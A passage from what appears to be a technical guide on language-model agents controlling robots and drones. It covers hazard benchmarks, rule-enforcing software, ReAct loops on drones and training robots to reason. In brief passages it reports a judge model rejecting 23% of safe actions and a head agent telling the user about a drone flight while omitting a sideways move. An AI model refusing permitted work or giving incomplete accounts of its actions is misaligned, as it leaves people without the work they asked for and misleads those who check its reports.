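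The gap between recognising hazards and dealing with them depended on the type of hazard. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised and dealt with every fire hazard, but it recognised 76.5% of trip hazards and dealt with only 11.8%. The real figures could be lower, because Torres-Fonseca and colleagues gave the model a correct history of the task at each step, so earlier mistakes couldn't affect the result.

CAPSafe covers 243 longer household tasks with about 12 hazards each, such as a metal spoon in a microwave, an expired potato or a dirty plate. Some hazards arise only at the end, if the agent leaves a stove on or a cabinet open. Farag and colleagues first asked nine models to judge single actions, then had them plan whole tasks. The table shows results for six of the models, in percent.

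| Model | Unsafe actions recognised | Safe actions accepted | Tasks completed safely, basic prompt | Tasks completed safely, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2 | 77.3 | 35.8 | 78.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 97.4 | 84.0 | 25.1 | 53.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.4 | 78.6 | 25.9 | 63.8 |
| Qwen3, 32B | 91.8 | 93.4 | 15.6 | 31.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 | 89.6 | 16.5 | 44.9 |
| Mistral, 7B | 63.4 | 73.2 | 10.7 | 15.6 |

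Part of the drop from the first column to the last two occurs because errors accumulate across hazards. A model that catches 91.8% of hazards, independently of one another, would avoid all 12 only $0.918^{12} \approx 36\%$ of the time. But this doesn't explain Gemini 3 Pro's results. At 99.2% per hazard, it should avoid all 12 about 91% of the time, yet with the basic prompt it did so in only 37% of tasks, including those it didn't finish. The basic prompt didn't mention safety, whereas the questions about single actions included a safety reminder. The model could evidently recognize the hazards but often didn't avoid them without a reminder.

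Better prompts helped a great deal. Gemini 3 Pro's 78.2% came from a prompt with examples of avoiding hazards, a summary of the kinds of hazard in the test, and a request to check the plan before carrying it out. A household robot would not have such a summary for its particular kitchen. Checking the plan also had a drawback for some models. GPT-5 mini's plans became safer, but it completed fewer tasks, so its rate of safe completion fell from 53.1% to 48.2%.

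CAPSafe counts minor failures, such as an open cabinet, as well as serious ones, such as a fire. Even so, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 triggered roughly 15% of the high-severity hazards. Newer, stronger models may do better, but a robot that cooks every day would need a far lower rate.

#### Rules outside the model

Since prompts don't make a model reliable enough, engineers put the most important rules in ordinary software between the model and the motors. The model can still output a forbidden action, but this software blocks it.

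The simplest rules are geometric. PEACE checks every movement command against an altitude range and a geofence, a boundary around the takeoff point. If the model requests too great a height, the software reduces it to the limit. If a command would take the drone across the boundary, the software cancels it and returns an error so the model can replan. Software that changes a command should also report the change, because otherwise the model may plan its next step from a height the drone never reached.

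Other rules check conditions that change during the task. Before Thea's mobile base moves, a program that the model can't skip takes a new distance reading. It blocks navigation if no direction is safe and shortens a direct movement if an obstacle is too close. Thea also stops after too many failures, so it can't continue indefinitely. Wang and colleagues put advice about a tool in its description, but they use code to enforce any rule that they can't rely on the model to follow.

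A robot arm needs more detailed checks. In *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs*, Hong, Wei and Zhang (2026) built a system that rejects malformed commands, then plans the arm's path in a 3D model of the scene. The arm moves only if it can follow the path without a collision. On a real arm, the system succeeded in up to 80% of trials on pouring tasks, with ten trials per task. The checks can rule out a planned collision, but they depend on an accurate model of the scene and don't ensure that the liquid ends up in the cup.

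Safety rules that depend on context are harder to write than rules about position. A geofence requires only a position, but a rule against heating metal requires knowing what the spoon is made of. Some systems therefore use a second language model as a judge. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) describes AutoRT, in which a model screens proposed tasks against a written "robot constitution", and RoboGuard, which checks plans before the robot starts. RoboGuard reduced the execution of unsafe plans from 92% to below 2.5%. But it can't respond to a hazard that appears after the check, so a robot among people also needs checks during the task.

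*AgentSpec* (2025) enforces written rules while the agent is running. In its tests, a household agent carried out no hazardous instructions in any of ten categories and could still do harmless tasks. This is an impressive result, but the rules can only block hazards that someone thought to describe.

External checks also have drawbacks. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that a check just before the action can work even if every earlier defence has failed, but may add delay and stop the robot unnecessarily. A large model may be too slow to check rapid movements, just as it is too slow to control them. It may also be too cautious. In CAPSafe, Gemini 3 Pro recognised nearly every unsafe action but also rejected 23% of the safe ones. At that rate, if it had to approve each step of a 20-step task, it would almost certainly stop the robot unnecessarily at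 least once.

#### Asking a person

Some decisions depend on what the owner wants, such as whether the robot may throw away a piece of paper. Thea has one tool that asks the user a question and waits for the answer, and another that only sends a notice. The model can use the question tool to choose between two similar objects, confirm a doubtful action or get permission to touch something personal. The answer goes into the context as an observation, and the memory can store it as a standing preference so the robot doesn't ask again.

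In Thea, the model's output determines when the user is consulted, so a hazard the model misses will not trigger a question. The harness should require approval for actions with serious consequences, such as turning on a stove, even when the model detects no problem. The list of such actions should be short, because a person who has to approve every step may soon stop reading the requests. The user also needs a way to intervene without being asked, such as the emergency stop that Mobipick's user pressed before the gripper hit the table.

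## ReAct on drones

A drone agent can run the same loop as Mobipick, but flying gives the model more to keep track of and fewer safe ways to stop. The drone's position has three dimensions, and a direction such as "left" depends on which way the drone is facing. The battery drains throughout the flight, including while the model is reasoning. A drone would fall if its motors stopped, so unlike a wheeled robot, it can pause only by hovering or landing. Iannoli explains in *Autonomous Control of Drone Swarms Using AI Agents* that fixed-wing drones, which can't hover, use less energy in forward flight. The agents below all fly drones that can hover.

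### Directions and coordinates

Suppose a drone's heading is $\psi$, measured clockwise from north. If it flies $f$ metres forward and $r$ metres to its right, its position changes by

$$\Delta_{\text{east}} = f\sin\psi + r\cos\psi, \qquad \Delta_{\text{north}} = f\cos\psi - r\sin\psi$$

For example, if a drone faces north, turns 90° clockwise and then flies 4 metres left, $\psi = 90°$ and $r = -4$. The drone moves 4 metres north, because its left after the turn is the direction it faced before.

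Programs also list coordinates in different orders. Lim, Khor and colleagues (2025) point out in *Taking Flight with Dialogue* that PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, uses north, east and down, while robotics software commonly uses east, north and up. A point 4 metres north of the start and 1 metre above it is (4, 0, −1) in the first system and (0, 4, 1) in the second. A model that confuses the two sends the drone sideways or gets the sign of the height wrong.

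*GSCE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a prompt can reduce such errors. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o wrote programs for 44 movement tasks in a simulator, including the turn-and-fly-left task above. A run succeeded only if the drone passed through every intermediate position in the right order.

| Prompt | GPT-4 Turbo, success (%) | GPT-4o, success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| List of functions only | 7.6 | 17.4 |
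| With written rules about directions | 51.5 | 59.8 |
| With three worked examples | 66.7 | 65.9 |
| With rules and examples | 90.9 | 89.4 |

Most of the failures with the basic prompt therefore came from missing information about the coordinate system, which a builder can add to the prompt in a few lines. Wang and colleagues also write that reasoning steps in the examples helped, but the tick marks in their results table indicate the opposite, so their effect is unclear. The models wrote each program in one attempt, without feedback, so the experiment doesn't show whether a ReAct loop would have caught the errors.

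### ReActEval

At the industrial company Hitachi, Herron, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Agentic Framework for Autonomous Drone-Based Visual Inspection*, put a version of ReAct on drones that inspect equipment. A head agent turns the user's request into a plan and an expected outcome for each drone. A separate worker agent flies each drone, using three model calls per step:

1. Reason: choose the next action from the plan, the drone's state and the record so far.
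2. Act: turn that choice into a function call.
3. Evaluate: compare the new state with the plan, decide whether the task is finished, and write notes for the next step.

The worker can take off, land, move, rotate, tilt the camera and take a picture. It can also send a picture to a vision model, which can describe the scene or read a gauge. The `move` function takes a direction and a distance, such as "forward" and 10 metres, and works out the new position from the drone's heading. The worker's record starts over with each task, while the head agent keeps a log of the whole session.

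Herron and colleagues compared this method, ReActEval, with two simpler ones. Their ReAct worker has no Evaluate call and decides during the Reason call when to stop. Their Act-only worker goes straight to the function call. All three work from the head agent's plan, so even the Act-only worker has some written reasoning in its context. The head agent's plan resembles the single initial plan that did so well in ALFWorld.

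#### The tasks and scores

Two simulated drones carried out 16 tasks worth 63 points. Eight easy tasks, such as taking off or rotating, were worth 14 points. Five medium tasks, such as flying in a square with 3-metre sides, were worth 36. Three hard tasks, worth 13, left more of the planning to the agents. In one, a drone had to fly to a pressure gauge at (4, 18, 6) and report its reading.

Easy and medium tasks earned one point for each correct function call, and hard tasks earned one for each completed part. Scoring for a task stopped at the first wrong call, even if later calls were correct.

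| Model | Method | Easy (of 14) | Medium (of 36) | Hard (of 13) | Share of all points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | ReActEval | 14 | 13 | 2 | 0.460 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | ReAct | 14 | 18 | 2 | 0.540 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Act-only | 14 | 21 | 1 | 0.571 |
| GPT-4.1 | ReActEval | 13 | 34 | 4 | 0.810 |
| GPT-4.1 | ReAct | 13 | 30 | 2 | 0.714 |
| GPT-4.1 | Act-only | 13 | 30 | 4 | 0.746 |
| o4-mini | ReActEval | 14 | 34 | 6 | 0.857 |
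| o4-mini | ReAct | 14 | 29 | 4 | 0.746 |
| o4-mini | Act-only | 14 | 33 | 3 | 0.794 |
| o3 | ReActEval | 13 | 34 | 10 | 0.905 |
| o3 | ReAct | 14 | 32 | 6 | 0.825 |
| o3 | Act-only | 13 | 32 | 5 | 0.794 |

ReActEval did best with the three stronger models and worst with GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest. Herron and colleagues conclude that a model needs a certain level of ability before extra reasoning steps help.

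Plain ReAct beat Act-only by two points with one of the four models, o3, and lost by two or three points with the other three. The experiment therefore gives some support for evaluating each action but almost none for adding a thought before it.

The way Herron and colleagues built the ReAct worker may partly explain this. In their printed algorithm, the worker carries out one more action after its Reason call has marked the task as finished, so it must either declare success before seeing the result of its last action or take an action it doesn't need. In Yao's version, finishing is an action, which the model takes after reading the last observation. This difference could matter because ReActEval reduced wrong and repeated function calls more than any other failures. The baseline is also unusual for o3 and o4-mini, which reason internally even without being prompted to.

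The small differences are uncertain for other reasons too. The 63 points come from only 16 tasks, and one early mistake can lose several points in a row. Herron and colleagues report one score for each combination, so the effect of chance is unknown.

#### What went wrong

One drone had to turn around, take a picture and land. Instead, it took a picture, landed, rotated, took another picture and rotated again. In the gauge task, another drone flew up 5 metres, forward 16 and right 4, which was exactly right given its start at (0, 2, 0) and the 1 metre it had gained at takeoff. It then took a picture and stopped without reading the gauge. Early stopping was about equally common with all three methods, so the Evaluate call did not prevent it.

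### How one wrong coordinate spread

Herron and colleagues print a full ReActEval run in which GPT-4.1 nano had to fly a drone forward 4 metres, take a picture and describe it. The drone started at (0, 0, 0), and "forward" in this simulator is along the second axis, so after takeoff it should have taken the picture at (0, 4, 1). The plan instead gave the target as (4, 0, 0).

| Step | Action | New position | Evaluation |
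|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take off | (0, 0, 1) | Ready to move forward. |
| 2 | Move forward 4 m | (0, 4, 1) | The first coordinate is still 0 instead of 4, so move right 4 m. |
| 3 | Move right 4 m | (4, 4, 1) | The drone is at the target for the picture. |
| 4 | Take a picture | (4, 4, 1) | The task is complete. |

After step 2 the drone was in the right place. The evaluation compared that position with the wrong target and called for a correction, which moved the drone 4 metres away. The new position didn't match the wrong target either, but the next evaluation accepted it. The worker then ended the task without describing the picture. The head agent told the user that the drone had moved forward 4 metres and taken a picture, but didn't mention the sideways move.

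Herron and colleagues attribute the error to the small model, and o4-mini did complete the same task. But their prompts also contradict each other. An example in the head agent's prompt turns "move forward 5 meters" into the position (5, 0, 1), which puts "forward" on the first axis, while an example in the worker's prompt puts it on the second. GPT-4.1 nano's (4, 0, 0) is what one would expect if it copied the head agent's example. In o4-mini's run, the plan apparently kept the instruction in words, as "fly forward 4 meters", and left the geometry to the `move` function.

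The worker also had no way to trace the mistake. Its prompts include the head agent's plan but not the user's request, so the Evaluate call could only check the drone's position against a target that was already wrong. Passing the original request to the worker would be an easy improvement. Keeping relative directions in words until ordinary software converts them would also help.

### What the Hitachi simulation left out

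In this simulator, a correctly written command always succeeded. No gust pushed the drone off course and no movement stopped short, so the Evaluate call never had to detect a failed action, which would be its main purpose on a physical drone. The simulated state also did not include a battery level.

Simulated flight took no time, so the reported times cover only the model calls. They depended far more on the model than on the method. On medium tasks, o3 took between 28 and 40 seconds and GPT-4.1 took about 7. A real drone would hover for much of that time. Herron and colleagues also flew two real drones in a mock industrial setting, where one photographed a picture of a gauge and the vision model described its reading. They give no scores for these flights but found them considerably harder than the simulation.

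### Flying from camera images

A newer benchmark, DroneCATS, includes the delays. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*, built it at the Korean company NAVER Cloud and published it in September 2026. At each step the model receives the instruction, one frame from the drone's forward camera and a list of its last five actions. It replies with one of four actions:

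- `go` flies towards a point that the model marks in the image, with a distance in metres.
- `rotate` turns the drone in place by up to 90°.
- `think` makes the drone hover. On its next call, the model fills in a short form before it chooses an action.
- `finished` declares that the drone has arrived.

In the form after `think`, the model records whether the target is in view, whether it matches the instruction and whether the drone is getting closer. It also describes the frame and plans the next action. In ReAct's terms, this is a sparse thought with a fixed layout. Park and colleagues set the models' built-in reasoning to the lowest level available, because the drone could lose a moving target during a long reasoning call.

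With `go`, the model never has to work out a position in the room. If it marks a point in an image $W$ pixels wide, at horizontal position $p_x$, and gives a distance $d$, ordinary software computes how far to the right the drone should go:

$$d_x = \frac{p_x - W/2}{f}\,d, \qquad f = \frac{W}{2\tan(\phi/2)}$$

where $\phi$ is the camera's field of view. For a 90° camera, $f = W/2$. A point three quarters of the way across the image, at a distance of 4 metres, is therefore 2 metres to the right and 4 metres ahead. The model that confused (4, 0, 0) with (0, 4, 0) would have had nothing to confuse here.

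Park and colleagues compared this pointing agent with one based on another benchmark, MissionBench, which moves the drone with eight relative commands. Using Gemini 3.7 Flash, each agent reached a visible, stationary target in 9 of 10 flights. When the target moved, the pointing agent succeeded in 6 of 20 flights and the other in none. The agents also differ in their prompts and in how many images they receive, so pointing may not be the only reason for the different results.

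#### Scores by model and task

The target could be visible at the start or behind the drone, and it could stay still or move. A flight counted as a success if the model declared arrival while the target was in view and within 5 metres outdoors or 2.5 metres indoors. The table gives percentages from 40 simulated flights for each model and task.

| Model | Seconds per call | Visible, still | Hidden, still | Visible, moving | Hidden, moving | Came close enough, all tasks | Succeeded, all tasks |
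|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.5 | 87.5 | 67.5 | 55 | 47.5 | 72.5 | 64.4 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 2 | 2.0 | 62.5 | 47.5 | 70 | 50 | 65 | 57.5 |
| GPT-5 | 1.4 | 55 | 37.5 | 62.5 | 65 | 71.2 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9 | 57.5 | 47.5 | 40 | 40 | 51.2 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3.5, 27B | 1.0 | 60 | 45 | 25 | 27.5 | 40.6 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 1.4 | 32.5 | 15 | 32.5 | 5 | 63.1 | 21.2 |
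| Qwen3.5, 4B | 1.0 | 12.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 0 | 18.8 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3.5, 2B | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13.8 | 0 |
| Cosmos3-Edge, 2B | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 26.2 | 0 |
| Cosmos3-Edge, 2B, fine-tuned | 0.6 | 35 | 35 | 27.5 | 27.5 | 32.5 | 31.2 |

With 40 flights, a single score has a standard error of 6 to 8 points, so the order of neighbouring models is uncertain.

The smaller models often failed because they didn't stop. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model came close enough to succeed in 63.1% of its flights but succeeded in only 21.2%. In one flight it was within range from the seventh step but never declared arrival in 83 steps. Yao and colleagues' agents had a similar problem when they failed to finish before the step limit, but here the drone keeps flying.

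The scoring is lenient, however, about wrong declarations of arrival. A wrong declaration only uses up time, so a model can keep declaring arrival until one attempt counts. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model declared arrival about 39 times per flight, and Gemini 3.7 Flash 2.5 times. A drone that repeatedly reported arrival by mistake would not be much use to its owner. If only one declaration were allowed, the success rate would probably be lower for many of these models.

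#### Moving targets and slow models

Gemini 3.7 Flash was best at finding still targets, while the two frontier models with the fastest replies were best with moving ones. The moving targets were slow, at 0.3 metres per second outdoors, but the drone had to wait for the model's next reply after each step. A step covered at most 3 metres and took 2.5 seconds, so the drone averages at most 0.5 metres per second with a 3.5-second reply and about 0.77 with a 1.4-second reply. If the target is moving directly away, the faster model closes the gap more than twice as quickly (0.47 against 0.2 metres per second).

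Results from a second simulator support this explanation. It ran about eleven times slower than real time, so a target hardly moved during a model call. In this simulator, Claude Opus 5 rose from fourth place to second, and the fine-tuned Cosmos model fell to 18%. The scene and the image quality also changed, and each model made only 28 flights, so speed may not account for the whole shift.

The `think` action had a drawback for the same reason. When Park and colleagues removed it, success with moving targets rose from 29.1% to 37.8%, averaged over the ten models. Their overall averages imply that success with still targets fell from about 35% to 30%, though that drop could be due to chance. The prompt also changed, and now told a stuck model to turn or move instead of thinking. Still, the pattern is plausible, because pausing to think can correct a mistake but lets a moving target get away.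 In one flight, Gemini Robotics-ER 2 was approaching the wrong car, used `think`, noted that the car didn't match the instruction, and then found the right one.

Giving models the camera images from the last five steps didn't help most of them either. It lowered the average success rate from 32.1% to 27.9% and slowed nearly every model. Only the fine-tuned model clearly benefited, with its success rate rising from 31.2% to 43.8%.

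#### Real flights

Park and colleagues then flew a DJI Tello, a small indoor quadcopter, with five of the models. A person judged whether each declaration was made within 1.5 metres of the target. The table gives successes out of five flights per task.

| Model | Visible, still | Hidden, still | Visible, moving | Hidden, moving | Total (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
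| Claude Opus 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Cosmos3-Edge, 2B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cosmos3-Edge, 2B, fine-tuned | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 11 |

The fine-tuned model learned from about 51,000 examples made from public photographs with depth measurements, none from the test scenes. Park and colleagues emphasise that it outperformed the frontier models in real flight, but its overall lead over Gemini 3.7 Flash is only two flights, which could easily be chance. Its advantage with moving targets is more convincing, at five successes in ten flights against none. The video and radio links added delay to every step, which hurt the slower models most.

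### Several drones

DroneCATS also has tasks for four drones, such as finding three signs, adding their numbers and flying to the sign that shows the sum. In one arrangement, a single model received all four camera images and chose all four actions. In the other, each drone was flown by its own agent, which followed a written order from a commander, much like Hitachi's workers and head agent.

All nine models that had no drone training did better as commanders than when they flew the drones themselves. Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in 93.3% of runs as a commander and 50% when flying the drones. This was partly because a call that produced four actions took so long that the drones moved only about eight times a minute, compared with 29 under a commander. Small models also tended to give all four drones the same action.

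The flying agents always used Gemini Robotics-ER 2, so for weak models both the structure and the model flying the drone improved. The fairest comparison is for Gemini Robotics-ER 2 itself, whose score rose from 53.3% to 76.7%.

The commander also had to keep reading results. When Gemini 3.7 Flash gave each drone just one order at takeoff, it failed all ten adding tasks, because no plan written then could have included the sum. When it could issue new orders during the flight, it completed eight.

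#### Ten drones through a tool interface

In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues (2026) tested six language models, with one model at a time controlling ten simulated drones without camera images. The model controlled the drones through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for describing tools to language models. It could read each drone's position and battery and call functions for actions such as taking off, flying to a position and landing. Each model ran each mission ten times.

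In the first mission, the drones had to spread out over a field of 400 by 300 metres, and a planning tool calculated each drone's hovering position and height. GLM 4.7 succeeded every time, but GPT-5.2 succeeded only twice. GPT-5.2 often got the drones to the right places but failed to land them and switch off their motors, although the harness was designed to insert a reminder if the model tried to finish while drones were still in the air. In a harder mission, the drones had to cross each other's paths to form a star. GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 60%, but still had three collisions in ten runs.

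In another mission, the drones had to collect readings from four ground sensors and start irrigation if average humidity was at most 57% or the temperature was at least 30°C. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 collected all the readings in 90% of runs but made the right decision in only 40%, no better than chance. Averaging three humidity readings and comparing the result with a threshold takes one line of code, so a builder should give the model a tool that does this and returns the answer. A second tool should land every drone at the end of a mission.

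### How much the model should control

Lim and colleagues tested small models that can run on a local computer. A vision model detected whether the target was in view, and a language model then output a single command to turn by up to 90° or move by up to 3 metres. The prompt ruled out written reasoning, so this was an Act-only design. Three language models with 3 to 4 billion parameters produced a valid command every time. However, the simulated drone often stopped short of the target or overshot it, and came within half a metre in only 30% to 40% of flights.

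A valid command is therefore a very weak sign of a good one. A fourth model, DeepSeek-LLM, often wrote reasoning despite the instruction. Only 38% of its outputs were valid, and it reached the target in at most 5% of flights. The software rejected any reply that contained extra text, so this result doesn't show that reasoning makes a drone fly badly. Lim and colleagues didn't test a version that allowed thoughts. Each pair of models made only 20 flights, so the differences among the three better models mean little.

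DroneServer leaves most of the flying to the autopilot. In *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) connected eleven models to the PX4 and ArduPilot autopilots through 98 MCP tools. Eight of the eleven completed at least 90% of six simulated flying missions. On real quadcopters, models from five companies flew a mission they had not seen before and succeeded in all ten attempts. These missions used commands such as "go to this location", so the scores are not comparable with those of models that steer by camera.

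Several of DroneServer's features address the problems described above:

- Positions in different coordinate systems have separate tools, so the model can't pass a number without choosing a system.
- A waiting tool holds the next command until the drone is ready. Without one, a model may order a takeoff and a flight to another place in immediate succession, and the drone flies into the ground before it has gained height.
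- On long missions, the server sends the drone home when its battery falls to 25% and lands it at 10%, without consulting the model.
- A geofence stops forbidden flights. In 110 trials that tested it, no drone left the permitted area.

Long missions were still difficult. A fixed script flew a 37.8-minute survey successfully, but six of nine attempts failed when a model supervised the same mission. Ramos Silva and Burke trace part of the trouble to their own tools, which reported on the whole mission from information about only one leg. The models acted on those reports, and a ReAct agent can fail when its observations are wrong even if it reasons well.

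### Choosing a design

Planning once, as PEACE does, is usually enough for a survey between known coordinates. A ReAct loop is worth the delays it adds when the drone has to discover something during the flight, such as what a sign shows.

A strong model with an evaluation after each action is a reasonable choice for inspecting stationary equipment. The drone can hover or land while the model reasons, and o3 scored ten out of 13 points on Hitachi's hard tasks, the best of any combination. The evaluator should receive the user's original request and a measured position as well as the plan. If the battery allows only a few minutes of flight, a faster model without the evaluations may finish more of the job.

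With a small model such as GPT-4.1 nano, extra calls gave errors more chances to spread. It is better to give such a model short commands that use relative directions or points in an image, and to use software to detect when the drone has arrived if a sensor can measure that. If the task is narrow and the builder can produce training data, fine-tuning is a better use of effort than writing a longer prompt. The fine-tuned Cosmos model flew far better than the original, but its success rate as a commander was only 3.3%.

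A drone following a moving target needs a model that replies in about a second or less, and it should pause to reason only when it has lost the target. If a larger model is needed to understand the instruction, it can choose the target and a faster model can follow it. The same division suits a group of drones, with a strong model as commander and a fast agent on each aircraft.

Plain ReAct and Act-only performed very similarly in Hitachi's tests, so a builder should compare them on the actual drone before having the model write a thought at every step. Twenty flights per version are enough to detect only a large difference. The test should include wind, a low battery and at least one command that fails.

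## Training robots to reason between movements

In a ReAct-style robot, a planner writes out its reasoning about which skill to use, and separate software moves the joints. Developers can instead train a vision-language-action model, which produces the movements itself, to reason in writing. The model writes some text, outputs a short movement, receives a new camera image and repeats.

Text and actions alternate in one sequence, as in ReAct, but the actions are motor commands that last a few seconds at most, instead of named skills. The model also learns its reasoning from thousands of labelled robot recordings, whereas a ReAct agent needs only a few examples in its prompt or none. Let $o$ be the current image, $\ell$ the instruction, $z$ the reasoning and $a$ the movement. The model first writes $z$ and then chooses $a$ with $z$ in its context:

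$$\pi(z, a \mid o, \ell) = \pi(z \mid o, \ell)\;\pi(a \mid z, o, \ell)$$

### Embodied chain of thought

*Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zawalski, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced this kind of training. The team started from OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters that outputs each movement as seven tokens. Models of that size reason poorly when merely prompted to think step by step, so the team trained theirs to write six items before every movement. The examples below are based on a run in which a robot had to put a carrot in a bowl.

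| Item | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The instruction in other words | Put the carrot in the red bowl. |
| Plan | All the steps | Move to the carrot, grasp it, move to the red bowl, release it. |
| Subtask | The current step and the reason for it | The robot has grasped the carrot, so move to the bowl. |
| Move | A direction and the reason for it | The bowl is to the right, so move right. |
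| Gripper | The gripper's position in the image | A pair of pixel coordinates |
| Objects | What is in view and where | A name and a box in pixel coordinates for each object |

The first three items could come from a ReAct agent. The last three connect the plan to the current image, which matters because a correct plan doesn't help if the model confuses the carrot with something else. In ReAct's terms, all six are dense thoughts because the model writes them every time, even when nothing has changed.

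#### How software wrote the labels

The training data came from Bridge V2, a collection of about 60,000 demonstrations in which people steered a robot arm by remote control. Those recordings contain more than 2.5 million individual steps, far too many for people to label by hand, so Zawalski and colleagues automated the work:

1. A vision-language model described the scene.
2. An object detector used that description to find the objects and draw boxes around them.
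3. A program worked out the direction of movement from the arm's recorded positions over the next four steps.
4. Two vision models located the gripper in the image.
5. Gemini 1.0 received the instruction, the scene description and the movements, and wrote the plan, the current subtask and short reasons for both the subtask and the movement.

This took seven days. Gemini wrote a reason for each movement after a person had made it, whereas Yao and colleagues' annotators typed their thoughts while solving each task. The labels are therefore plausible explanations, but the person at the controls may have had a different reason.

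#### What the reasoning added

Zawalski and colleagues tested each method 314 times on a real robot arm. Many of the tasks involved objects or instructions that were not in the training data. The researchers used one camera position that matched the training data and one that didn't. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model | Familiar camera view | New camera view |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, no reasoning | 44 | 30 |
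| OpenVLA, reasoning about subtasks only | 48 | 48 |
| OpenVLA, all six items | 66 | 64 |
| RT-2-X, no reasoning | 47 | 48 |

The model with reasoning beat the same model without it by 22 and 34 points, and both gains are at least four standard errors. It also did better than RT-2-X, which is about eight times larger and learned from more robot data. Reasoning about subtasks alone made no clear difference in the familiar view. Including the movement, gripper and object items added another 16 to 18 points.

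The largest gains were on instructions that required some interpretation. When the robot had to put "the edible object" in a bowl, success rose from 25% to 88% in the familiar view and from 13% to 100% in the new one. However, success at putting a mushroom in a tall cup fell from 80% to 30% in the familiar view.

Written reasoning also lets a person correct the robot. On three of the hardest tasks, the model succeeded 32% of the time. Zawalski and colleagues then let a person interrupt each run once with a remark such as "the cup is tall". ChatGPT rewrote the reasoning to fit the remark, and the robot used the new version for five steps. The success rate rose to about 80%. Models without reasoning received similar help through a rewritten instruction and gained less. The keychain example in ALFWorld shows the same kind of correction, but this experiment tested it over many runs.

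People can also read the reasoning to find out why a robot failed. In one run the robot reached for a hammer instead of a screwdriver, and the text showed that the model had labelled the hammer as a screwdriver. Zawalski and colleagues warn that the model could still write one plan and carry out another, though they found that the text and movement usually agreed.

#### The cost in speed

With reasoning, the model generates about 350 tokens per movement instead of seven. Much of this text, such as the plan, stays the same between movements, so Zawalski and colleagues tried keeping the higher-level parts fixed for five steps, which made the robot 24% faster. Running two copies of the model, one to update the plan and one to move the arm, made it 40% faster but required twice the computing power. Neither change lowered the success rate, although 25 trials per version were too few to detect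 a small drop. *Fast ECoT* (2025) also reuses earlier reasoning to save time.

### Dropping the reasoning at run time

These savings still leave the robot slow. A more drastic option is to use the reasoning only in training and have the robot move without writing anything. Whether that works depends on why the reasoning helps. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, tested three explanations:

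- Learning to write the reasoning teaches the model to notice useful features of an image, such as where the objects are.
- The reasoning makes training easier, because the model can first learn to turn "move right" into a movement and only later learn to do so from an image alone.
- The extra tokens give the model more computation before it has to choose a movement.

If the first or second explanation is right, a trained robot may not need to write out its reasoning. Chen and colleagues built a different version of the training to test each explanation and compared the versions on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks for a robot arm.

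| Version | Training | Text written on the robot | Result on LIBERO-90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | Write the reasoning, then the movement | Reasoning | 90.8% success |
| Reasoning dropout | The same, but some examples omit the reasoning | None | 89.4% success |
| Reasoning first | Learn to write reasoning, then learn to move | None | 5.4 points better than no reasoning |
| Both at once | Half the examples have only reasoning, half only movements | None | 1.9 points better |
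| Scaffolding | Read the reasoning but learn only the movement | None | 2.9 points better |
| Empty tokens | Put meaningless tokens before the movement | Meaningless tokens | 3.8 points worse |

The robot lost only 1.4 points when it stopped writing its reasoning, so most of the benefit in this simulator came from training. The result for empty tokens counts against the third explanation, at least for the small model tested, which had about 1 billion parameters. Rows of dots did not help with math problems or locked files either.

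The results on a real arm were different. Chen and colleagues ran 444 trials on tasks like those of Zawalski and colleagues, and full reasoning did best. The two versions they tried without written reasoning, dropout and reasoning first, also beat the standard model. In the most direct comparison, the dropout model did better with written reasoning switched on than off. With it off, the model more often picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle, mistakes that the written object positions and directions would help to prevent.

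Chen and colleagues suspect that LIBERO-90 is too narrow for written reasoning to matter. The plan and the objects barely change between runs of the same task, so a model can memorise them. The real-world tasks vary more. Similarly, in ALFWorld, one plan at the start was enough for familiar chores in an unchanging room.

On the same graphics card, without optimised software, the robot chose 3 to 4 movements a second without written reasoning and 0.3 to 0.5 with it, at least a sixfold difference. At 0.4 movements a second, each decision takes 2.5 seconds, about as long as a call to a large model over the internet. Chen and colleagues describe their versions without written reasoning as only about three times faster, but they compare them with full reasoning run on a more powerful chip with optimised software.

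Dropping the text also prevents people from correcting it, and those corrections added 48 points on Zawalski and colleagues' hardest tasks. The dropout version is a reasonable compromise because its developers can switch the reasoning back on. A robot could skip the written reasoning during routine work and produce it when it gets stuck or a person wants to step in, much like an agent with sparse thoughts. Chen and colleagues did not test this. They recommend full reasoning for the highest success rate, dropout for a narrow set of tasks, and learning to reason first for a varied set. All three still require labelled reasoning for training.

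### Gemini Robotics 1.5

Google DeepMind has kept the written reasoning in both of the robot models described in its report *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025). Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 (ER stands for "embodied reasoning") is a vision-language model that plans and checks progress. Gemini Robotics 1.5 is a vision-language-action model that moves the robot.

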